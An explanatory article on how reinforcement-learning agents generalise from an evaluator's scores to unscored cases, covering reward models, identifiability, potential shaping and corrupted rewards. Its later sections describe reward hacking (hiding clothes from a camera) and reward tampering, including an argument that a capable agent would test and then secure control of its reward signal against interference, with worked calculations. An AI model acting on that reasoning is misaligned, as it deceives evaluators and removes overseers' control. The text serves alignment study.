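# How a reinforcement-learning agent predicts its evaluator's judgement in cases that were never scored

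## An agent, a separate evaluator and the cases nobody scored

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring its behaviour. The machine, or agent, tries out actions. A separate evaluator, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores them, and a training procedure changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have used this method to teach programs to play Atari games and simulated robots to do backflips, and it is now a standard stage in building language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The evaluator nearly always scores only a fraction of what the agent does, and it often sees only part of what it scores. In unscored cases, the agent acts on some generalisation from the scores it has received. A trained network may generalise from those scores differently from how an ideal reasoner should.

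### The loop and its vocabulary

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and takes an action. The world changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and sometimes a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end point, such as one game or one conversation with a chatbot.

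A single observation rarely reveals the whole situation. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze where the same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different move. A policy that uses only the current view will do worse there than one that uses the history, which is the whole sequence of past observations and actions.

Rewards often come late, so training usually uses the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later ones reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A value function gives the average return an agent can expect from a given situation if it follows a given policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the reward as a measure of current performance and the value function as a measure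 of long-run performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing the two first among its practical pitfalls.

In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. A policy-gradient method adjusts them directly. The basic version, REINFORCE, runs an episode, works out the return $G_k$ that followed each action $a_k$, and then applies the update

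$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\,\big(G_k - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the situation at step $k$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the policy $\pi_\theta$ more likely to choose $a_k$ in that situation. The baseline $b$ is roughly the return the agent has been getting. Suppose a robot has lately earned a 1 in six rooms out of ten and a 0 in the others, so $b$ is 0.6. Ignoring discounting, if the robot earns a 1 in the next room, the update makes everything it did there more likely, with weight 0.4. If it earns a 0, the update makes everything it did there less likely, with weight 0.6.

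The evaluator enters the formula only through $G_k$. The formula has no separate term for what she looked at or why she liked it. An episode that nobody scored contributes no term.

### Designer, evaluator, agent

Textbooks tend to treat the reward as part of the environment. Murphy's survey does so when defining the standard model, although one of its early diagrams has the agent compute its own rewards by comparing its state with a goal. Either convention is harmless for a board game, where the rules settle who won. But when the score is somebody's judgement, both conventions obscure the fact that three parties are involved: a designer who intends something, an evaluator who judges, and the agent.

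*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) separates the agent from its evaluator because users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want, so it helps to learn the objective from their feedback first and then train an agent to pursue it. This arrangement still leaves a gap between what people intend and how the evaluator judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this gap for language models whose answers another model marks against a checklist. Training optimises the policy to pass the checklist as the marker applied it during training, even where that differs from what the checklist was meant to capture.

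A small invented example makes the gap easier to see. A designer wants a robot that keeps rooms tidy. When the robot has finished a room, a fixed camera takes a photograph. A person who never enters the room looks at the photograph and gives a 1 or a 0, and software writes that number into a log, from which the training procedure reads it. The number in the log is the reward signal. Over the course of training the person scores 100 rooms, and in every one of them three statements agree:

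- the room is tidy;
- the person would approve the photograph;
- the software records a 1.

All three statements are true in some of the rooms, and all three are false in the rest. The designer cares about the first statement, the person can vouch for the second, and the training procedure receives the third.

### Four ways for a case to go unobserved

After training, the robot works in rooms that differ from the 100 in quite different ways.

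On an ordinary day, the agent tidies a familiar room full of familiar toys, and nobody takes a photograph. The person never scores this room, but she would have judged it just as she judged the others, and anyone could have obtained her score by asking for a minute of her time.

None of the 100 rooms contained a vase, but another room does. The robot could leave the vase on the table, move it to a shelf or drop it in the toy box. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. The person could still give a judgement if asked, though she may have no opinion about vases until she sees one.

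In a third room, the robot has pushed the dirty clothes under the sofa, where the camera cannot see them. More scoring would not help, because the evaluator would give a 1 to every photograph of such a room. The robot's sensors detect the clothes, so it has information about the room that its evaluator lacks.

Finally, the camera breaks, so the person receives no photograph and gives no score. The software enters a 1 by default, although toys cover the floor and nobody has judged it.

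| Case | Is the room tidy? | Would the person approve a photograph from a working camera? | What is in the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 scored rooms | Yes or no | Always the same answer | Always the matching number |
| An ordinary unscored day | Yes or no | The same answer | Nothing |
| A vase | Depends what counts as tidy for a vase | Unknown | Nothing |
| Clothes under the sofa | No | Yes | 1 |
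| Broken camera, toys on the floor | No | No | 1 |

The broken camera has counterparts in real training systems, which need a rule for what to record when no judgement arrives. In the system that *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes, a judging model gives scores that work out at between 5 and 25, and the reward defaults to 0 if it fails to produce a valid score. A fault in the judge can therefore leave an output with a lower reward than the worst judged output. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese language model, deals with answers that hit a length limit before they are finished. A zero would treat an unfinished answer as a wrong one, so the developers instead use the value function's prediction of the score the evaluator would have given the finished answer. Training stayed stable even when the limit cut off a fifth of the answers.

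### Predicting a person from a few comparisons

Predicting most of an evaluator's judgements became practical at scale in 2017, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. The method was needed because agents at the time required hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it was too expensive. For tasks such as cleaning a table, nobody knew how to write a scoring program either.

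Their system ran three processes at once. The agent acted in a simulator. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sums for two clips, $R_1$ and $R_2$, determine how likely the person is to prefer the first:

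$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal sums give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Since people make mistakes even in easy comparisons, the researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, a task that had no scoring program, from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The method did less well on the Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. Across these experiments, people gave feedback on under 1 per cent of the agent's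 interactions with its environment.

For the remaining 99 per cent, the agent learned from predictions, which could be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. The agents' play had changed since people judged it, and the remedy was to keep collecting comparisons throughout training.

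### How language models get their rewards

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text and then refine it in a stage that the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The same loop applies here on a different scale. The prompt is the observation, and each word or word fragment that the model writes is an action. In the simplest set-up, the whole response is one episode with a single reward at the end. The baseline is often the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

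The evaluator is usually automated, and an automated evaluator of a language model's outputs is called a grader. One common kind is a reward model like those of 2017, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Another is a second language model acting as judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of criteria whose separate marks are combined into one number. For mathematics and programming, developers can check outputs without a learned grader. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the makers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, ran programs the model wrote against test cases from a coding-exercise site. But as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, being able to check correctness does not settle what to reward or by how much, since developers may also care about style or length.

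Many graders may score the same model during training. *Step 3.5 Flash* lists rule-based checkers for code, logic and instruction-following, and model-based checkers for science questions. For open-ended requests, a reward model estimates how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference answer, and the reward drops to zero if the answer contains fabricated citations. Another judge checks research reports against a rubric and marks each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or failed. The developers found that the middle mark often disagreed with experts' judgements, so they reduced the three marks to two. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines a rubric score with a strict pass-or-fail test in a ratio of nine to one, and uses the test to keep the model from exploiting the looser rubric judge. When people later use such a model, there may be no grader running.

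### Two senses of modelling an evaluator

People who work on these systems sometimes remark that an agent "models" its evaluator. The word covers two claims.

The stronger claim is that the agent contains a prediction of the evaluator's score and uses it when choosing what to do. Some agents are built this way. Murphy describes one that keeps a probability distribution over the unknown reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. Suppose the tidying robot can put stray toys in a box or on a shelf, and starts by treating every approval rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each. After ten tries with the box and eight approvals, its estimate for the box is 0.75. Its estimate for the untried shelf is still 0.5, with a very wide spread. Such a robot can detect that its estimate for the shelf is uncertain and try the shelf to learn more.

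The weaker claim is that the agent is disposed to behave as if it had made such a prediction, which is all that REINFORCE requires. After enough updates, the policy may put every toy in the box. An onlooker could then fairly describe the robot as doing what it expects the person to approve, even if its network simply assigns high probability to "box" whenever a toy is in view.

Evidence that the agent has the disposition is therefore not evidence that it predicts the evaluator's judgement. Success in all 100 scored rooms is about equally probable under both hypotheses, so it does not support one over the other. Finding an explicit model of the evaluator elsewhere in the training system would not show that the agent makes the prediction either. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues did predict a person's judgements, but it was a separate network that supplied rewards, and the policy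 did not consult it when choosing an action.

Changing the evaluator is a better test. If the robot understands speech, the experimenter can tell it that a new person will judge the photographs and wants toys on the shelf. A robot that consults a prediction can switch before it receives any new reward, whereas one with a fixed habit needs new rewards first. This test isn't conclusive, because a robot trained through many such announcements could have learned a habit of obeying them. Murphy notes a similar ambiguity in networks with memory. They typically do not plan to gather information, because they don't explicitly represent their own uncertainty, but training across many related tasks can still produce information-gathering. Looking inside the network helps only if the experimenter also intervenes, because the network might contain a quantity that tracks the person's approval without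 using it. To show that the agent consults that quantity, the experimenter has to alter it and see the action change.

The two kinds of agent can behave differently in the unobserved cases. A robot that consults a prediction may find the prediction about the vase uncertain and stop to ask. A robot acting from habit will treat the vase like the most similar object it has already handled, possibly a toy.

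## Why past rewards do not fix a judgement on new cases

Many different rules fit the tidying robot's 100 scores, but they give different scores in the cases of the vase, the hidden clothes and the broken camera. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it. A reward function, which assigns a number to everything that can happen, is rarely identifiable. Sometimes this does no harm, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same actions. But in a new environment those functions can lead to different actions, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

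### Which reward functions fit the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) represents the source of any kind of feedback as a function $f$, which takes a reward function and returns the data the source would produce in unlimited quantity. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$.

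Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Let $R^*$ be the true reward function, and let $g$ be what we want to compute from it, such as the best policy in a particular house. The ambiguity is harmless if every $R'$ with $f(R') = f(R^*)$ also has $g(R') = g(R^*)$.

Suppose the robot learns the exact total reward of every episode that could happen in the training rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that this still leaves the reward function undetermined in two ways. It can be changed by a transformation called potential shaping, and it can assign any reward to events that no training episode can reach. If none of the rooms holds a vase, a reward function that fits the data perfectly can give the robot 1, 0 or minus a million for smashing one. The choice makes no difference until the robot is somewhere with a vase.

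Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, how often a person prefers one clip to another shows how much better it is. A person who never makes a mistake always picks the better clip, so their choices show only the ranking. Noisy choices therefore carry more information than perfect ones, at least if the noise follows exactly that formula and the person repeats each comparison many times. When outcomes are uncertain, the robot needs to know how much better one is than another. Knowing only that a spotless room beats a passable one and a passable one beats a chaotic one, it can't tell whether to prefer a passable room for certain or an even chance of a spotless or a chaotic one.

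### Potential shaping

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to rewrite a reward function without changing which policies are best. Pick any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives a number to each state of the world. Then replace the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take a world with two states, toys on the floor and toys in the box. The robot can move the toys or leave them alone, and it earns 1 for every step that ends with them in the box. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let $\Phi$ be 0 for the floor and 20 for the box.

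| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Floor to box | 1 | 1 + 18 − 0 = 19 |
| Toys stay in the box | 1 | 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 |
| Box to floor | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Toys stay on the floor | 0 | 0 |

The robot should behave exactly as before under the shaped reward, even though that reward subtracts a point for every step the toys stay in the box. If the toys start on the floor, boxing them and leaving them there returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, it returns 19 on the first step and loses a discounted total of 9 over the rest, which also comes to 10. Endlessly boxing the toys and tipping them out returns 5.26 under both.

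*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the short proof. When the discounted rewards are added up, each step's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels against the next step's $-\Phi(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps only the ends survive:

$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is bounded, the middle term approaches zero as the episode gets longer, and the last term depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every policy. Individual steps around a loop may still earn positive shaping rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

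The cancellation works only if the shaping and the agent use the same discount factor. Suppose a designer installs the shaped reward in a robot that looks further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99. Boxing the toys and leaving them there now gives a return of 19 − 99 = −80, while leaving them on the floor gives 0. The robot therefore never tidies, although tidying would have earned it 100 under the original reward.

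A smaller change in the discount factor can still change the robot's behaviour if the potential is larger. With a potential of 1,000 instead of 20, the robot stops tidying at any discount factor above 0.901. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result for methods that infer a reward from behaviour. If the data don't determine the shaping and the agent's actions have any effect on what happens next, then any change of discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward as wrong as their measure allows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that demonstrations can't determine the shaping, however rich the data.

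### When the world responds differently

With the discount factor held fixed, shaping stays harmless in any new environment, but another kind of ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the robot tosses toys towards the box and half of them land in it. The true reward is 1 for a toy in the box and 0 for a toy on the floor, which averages 0.5 per toss. A reward of −1,000 for the box and 1,001 for the floor has the same average. If a slightly better gripper raises the success rate to 51 per cent, the true average rises to 0.51, but the average under the second reward falls to about −19.5.

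Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution because it moves reward between the possible next states while keeping the average fixed. They prove that if the data show only averages, a reward function that fits the old data can have any average in the new environment wherever the odds of reaching each next state are different.

A competent person decides whether to toss based on how tosses turn out on average, so her demonstrations don't show how she judges each of the two outcomes. A robot that receives a score for each landing can distinguish them, but it loses this information if it keeps only an estimate of the average return from each action.

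The problem also disappears if the designer considers only reward functions that depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome. Skalse and Abate note that this works only if the true reward is one of these functions.

Varied training environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Every reward function that fits all the best behaviour in the first layout also fits the best behaviour in the second, but the reverse is not true. Teaching only in the second, less informative layout therefore leaves open some reward functions that fail in the first.

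Skalse and colleagues say that if the old and new environments share hardly any reachable states, the learned reward will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### Three hypotheses and 100 scores

An ideal reasoner's inductive bias is its prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Suppose the robot considers three hypotheses about what its reward depends on: whether the room is tidy (prior 0.6), whether the person would approve the photograph (0.3), or what the software records (0.1). Under each hypothesis, the predicted score has a 95 per cent chance of occurring, which allows for errors.

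In all 100 scored rooms the three predictions are the same, so the three hypotheses give the data the same probability, $L$. Bayes' rule then says

$$P(\text{tidy} \mid \text{100 scores}) = \frac{0.6\,L}{0.6\,L + 0.3\,L + 0.1\,L} = 0.6$$

The probability $L$ cancels, and would still cancel after a million such rooms. The robot may have learned to predict scores in ordinary rooms very well, but it has learned nothing about which hypothesis is right.

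The prior can therefore determine what the robot does. Suppose the effort of proper tidying subtracts 0.6 from the robot's reward, while pushing clothes under the sofa subtracts nothing. Proper tidying has a 95 per cent chance of earning a 1 under every hypothesis, so its expected reward is 0.95 − 0.6, or 0.35. Hiding the clothes has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.41, so a robot that maximises expected reward will hide them. If the tidiness hypothesis had started with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, the expected reward for hiding would be only 0.23, and the robot would tidy properly.

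Someone who distrusts priors can instead work out the full range of predictions that the data allow. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives such bounds on an agent's behaviour, and they don't depend on how probable each explanation is. For the hidden clothes, the chance of a 1 could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95, which isn't much help to a robot that has to act.

A single case can distinguish between the explanations that fit the 100 rooms if those explanations predict different scores for it. Suppose the robot hides the clothes once, the person approves the photograph, and the log shows a 1.

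| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a 1 | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.07 |
| Approval of the photograph | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.70 |
| The recorded number | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.23 |

The robot can now predict its scores better, but from the designer's point of view the score of 1 for hidden clothes was still a mistake. The calculation identifies the rule that produces the scores. It can't determine whether the scores are right, because that requires a model in which they can be wrong.

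### When the observed reward may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, supply one. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward, which is all that the agent receives:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

$C_s$ may leave the true reward unchanged in most states. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into a 1.

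"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true reward function from the start. Its no-free-lunch theorem assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that any true reward function may be combined with any corruption function. Under these assumptions, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

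The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$, and the corruption function reverses this flip before applying the original corruption. The observed rewards are therefore identical in both worlds, so the agent acts identically in both. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds sum to 1, so over 100 steps they sum to 100. If the best possible total in each world is 100 and the worst is 0, an agent that earns 90 in one world earns 10 in the other, with regrets of 10 and 90. Another policy can split the 100 points of regret differently, but its regret will be at least 50 in one of the two worlds.

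Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the assumptions remove any connection between observed and true reward. Their next result is more significant because its assumptions favour the agent. Only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can get from any state to any other and stay there, and high true rewards are common. The agent is also Bayesian and maximises expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. Even so, if two or more states can be corrupt, there are families of worlds where it loses almost all the reward it could have earned. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 of a point per step. This happens because, after exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, but that state is the worst in another world in the family that produces the same observations.

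The difficulty is that each state vouches only for itself. The robot in the shower learns what the shower is worth from a sensor that the shower has broken. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. Their example has two states, at most one of them corrupt:

| Feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
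|---|---|---|---|
| Each state reports on both | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | The same | (0, 1) |
| Each state reports on itself | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

When both reports cover both states and agree, they can be wrong only if both states are corrupt, which the assumption excludes. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward provided it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ other states. With $2q + 1$ reports, at most $q$ are wrong, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

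The tidying robot could use this to get around the broken camera by leaving the playroom, going somewhere with working equipment and asking the person about the toys on the playroom floor. It would not help with the hidden clothes. The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the robot is when it receives the report, but here the error depends on what the person can see. She would describe the room as tidy wherever the robot asked her, so a majority vote over her answers would still be wrong.

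### Does simplicity settle the choice?

One objection is that a sensible reasoner would dismiss mirror worlds in favour of a simpler explanation, such as "the reward is for tidy rooms". The usual way to formalise this preference is to measure a hypothesis by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and to halve its prior probability for each extra bit.

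A hypothesis's length depends on the programming language used to write it. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, because a language can give any hypothesis a one-character name. The constant stops mattering with unlimited data that discriminates between the hypotheses. The robot's 100 scores don't discriminate between its hypotheses, so the choice of language determines which one is more probable. A one-bit difference in length corresponds to the gap between priors of 0.6 and 0.3.

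Even in a reasonable language, the shortest description may not be the intended reading. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly how a person behaves and wants to know what she values. The observer has to split her behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns her values into actions, biases included. If one pair fits her behaviour, so does the pair with both signs reversed, in which she wants the opposite and reliably chooses what she likes least. Reversing the signs adds almost nothing to the description's length. Degenerate pairs, such as one whose planner produces her behaviour whatever she values, are close to the shortest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than these degenerate pairs, because a full account of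 human bias would need so much detail.

An evaluator's scores are a kind of behaviour, and different motives can explain the same behaviour. She would give the same 100 scores if she wanted tidy rooms and judged them well, or if she wanted untidy rooms and always judged them backwards. People dismiss the second explanation at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people do this using shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A robot's designers would have to give it some such assumption.

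Trained networks are biased towards simple functions, although they don't search through programs. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes this bias as a property of the whole learning set-up, whereas how well a network generalises also depends on the cases it meets later. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that researchers can strengthen or weaken the bias by changing the activation function, the small non-linear step inside each artificial neuron.

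Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for which rule a network will learn. It should be the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits this particular learner needs to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the average number of bits lost per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. Say a shortcut costs 100 bits and loses half a bit per example, while the intended rule costs 400 bits and loses nothing. The network should switch to the intended rule after 600 examples. In tests with handwritten digits, where colour or a watermark also predicted the answer, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. That is good support for the formula, although the images were partly artificial and the theory assumes that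 each candidate rule uses a separate feature.

For the tidying robot, tidiness and approval predict the 100 scores equally well, so $D$ is the same for both and only $L$ differs. Adding ordinary rooms won't make the network switch from one rule to the other. If the training data includes a few rooms with hidden clothes that receive a 1, approval becomes the better predictor, and more data of that kind will eventually favour it even if it is the more complicated rule.

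*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same difficulty for a network that answers questions about a guarded diamond. The network can report what the system's own model of the world implies, or work out what a person watching the video would believe. If people label only the easy cases and label them correctly, both methods get the same training loss. A single human error favours imitating the person. Simplicity could also favour imitation, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include cases where simulating the person is much simpler and faster than translating what the system has worked out.

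### What would make the intended reading the simple one

$L(p)$ depends on the learner, so designers have some control over it. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data lowers $L(p)$ for complex rules, because the network already contains much of the structure those rules need. If a robot's network already distinguishes tidy rooms from untidy ones, it needs to add little to express "reward tidiness". The same pretraining may also lower $L(p)$ for "reward what people approve of", especially if the data includes a lot of text about what people approve of, so the net effect is hard to predict.

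The robot's inputs also limit which rules it can use. If it received only the photograph the person sees, it could not base its actions on clothes the photograph leaves out. Sensors that detect those clothes let the robot use the tidiness rule, but they don't make it the easier rule.

Designers can also choose cases that raise $D$ for the wrong rule. Suppose the person walks into one room, looks under the sofa and gives a 0. If the probabilities again start at 0.6 for tidiness, 0.3 for approval of the photograph and 0.1 for the recorded number alone, that score changes them to 0.84, 0.02 and 0.14. The odds of the recorded-number hypothesis against tidiness remain one to six, because an accurate log fits both equally well.

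## Whether the reward stands for the world, the evaluator's opinion or the signal

The three hypotheses about the tidying robot's 100 scores place the source of its reward at different points along the chain that runs from the room through the photograph and the person's judgement to the log. Write $w$ for the state of the room, $p(w)$ for the photograph a working camera would take of it, and $n$ for the number the software records. Let $T$ be 1 for a tidy room and 0 for an untidy one, and let $J$ be 1 for a photograph the person would approve and 0 for one she would reject. The reward $R$ then has three possible readings:

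- the world reading, $R = T(w)$;
- the opinion reading, $R = J(p(w))$;
- the signal reading, $R = n$.

The reward for the hidden clothes is 0 if it stands for the world, and 1 if it stands for the evaluator's opinion or the signal. The reward for toys on the floor in front of a broken camera is 1 only if it stands for the signal.

$J$ stands for the person's standards during training, so if the robot later talks her into accepting toys on the floor, the reward under the opinion reading stays at 0 even though the log records 1s. On a pure matter of taste, such as which shelf looks best, the world and opinion readings agree as long as she can see the shelves, because there is no further fact for her to get wrong.

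Pushing the clothes under the sofa is reward hacking, which means getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluator scores. Disabling the camera to get the default 1 is reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces or delivers the reward. An older word for tampering is wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the word to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. A robot that takes the reward to stand for the signal won't necessarily tamper. If the camera sits in a locked case, tidying the room may be the robot's easiest way to get a 1.

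### A box and a camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would come to act as if its reward stood for the signal. In their thought experiment, the evaluator is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box is never wrong, it makes no difference whether the reward stands for the world or the evaluator's opinion, and the only other possibility is that it stands for the signal.

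Two models of the world fit the agent's past rewards equally well, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. The names come from the question in the philosophy of mind of why a perception represents a distant object and not the pattern of light on the retina.

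The agent can distinguish the distal model from the proximal model by holding a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.8 and the paper shows 1, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.8, while the proximal model correctly predicts 1.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

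1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

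The agent holds up the paper if the first four assumptions hold, and if all six hold, it then secures the camera against anyone who might interfere.

### Why no observation refutes the proximal model

The reward always reaches the agent through the camera, so it matches what the camera saw unless something goes wrong after the camera. An agent could refute the camera model by tampering with the wire behind the camera, but the result would favour a model in which the reward is the number in the wire. In the last model in this series, the reward is whatever number the learning algorithm receives. The agent can't refute this model, because it can only check it against that same number.

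Designers might try to rule such models out by holding the paper up to the camera themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the new data also fit a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera sees except when somebody presses the button.

The paper test refutes the distal model for an agent trying to predict the number it will receive. An agent that treats the number as a report about the box could instead conclude that the report was false. A person who warms a thermometer with her hand doesn't infer that the weather has changed, because she already knows what thermometers are for. The corrupted-reward framework of Everitt and colleagues includes both kinds of agent. One maximises the reward it expects to observe, and the other maximises the true reward it expects. Cohen and colleagues think the second kind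 has a problem too, because they find that any agent that learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The person with the thermometer can do so because of her prior knowledge, so the dispute is about how much of that knowledge designers can give an agent.

### What the test is worth

An agent may find the test worthwhile even if it considers the signal reading improbable. Suppose it gives that reading a credence, or subjective probability, of 0.01. It has 10,000 steps left and earns 0.8 a step through honest work. If the signal reading is right, controlling the camera would earn 1 a step, a gain of 0.2. The expected gain from finding out is therefore

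$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.2 = 20$$

The test takes about one step, so the agent loses at most 1 unit of reward by running it. Even with that loss, the test would be worth running at any credence above 0.0005.

Noise makes little difference. If each hypothesis predicts the score correctly only 95 per cent of the time, one test that favours the signal reading raises the agent's credence in that reading from 0.01 to 0.16, and three in a row raise it to 0.99, so the agent takes three steps instead of one.

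The time horizon matters much more. With only 500 steps left, the expected gain falls to 1 and barely makes up for what the agent gives up. A discount factor of 0.99 has a similar effect. All later steps together then count for as much as 99 undiscounted ones, so the expected gain is about 0.2, which is too little to be worthwhile.

### An older and shorter argument

The prediction that reward-maximising agents will tamper predates the example of the box and the camera. In 2011 Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. A reinforcement learner that uses the device gets a reward of 1 at every step, and one that doesn't gets less on average. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs, and that Ring and Orseau exempted agents whose goal is knowledge.

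Africa and Ting prove a version of the claim. They assume that one action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1, that the agent can take it in every state, and that an honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1. Let $Q$ be the best return the agent can get after a given action. Then, for any discount factor,

$$Q(\text{tamper}) - Q(\text{honest}) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

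An agent that tampers forever gets the maximum reward at every step, so one honest step loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ (at least 0.2 if honest work earns 0.8), and no later step can make up the loss. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by considering an action that sets every future reward to more than twice the highest legitimate reward.

Both proofs assume most of what is in dispute, namely that the agent already maximises the signal and that tampering carries no penalty, is permanent and is always available. Cohen and colleagues add an explanation of how an agent that was unsure what its reward depended on could come to maximise the signal.

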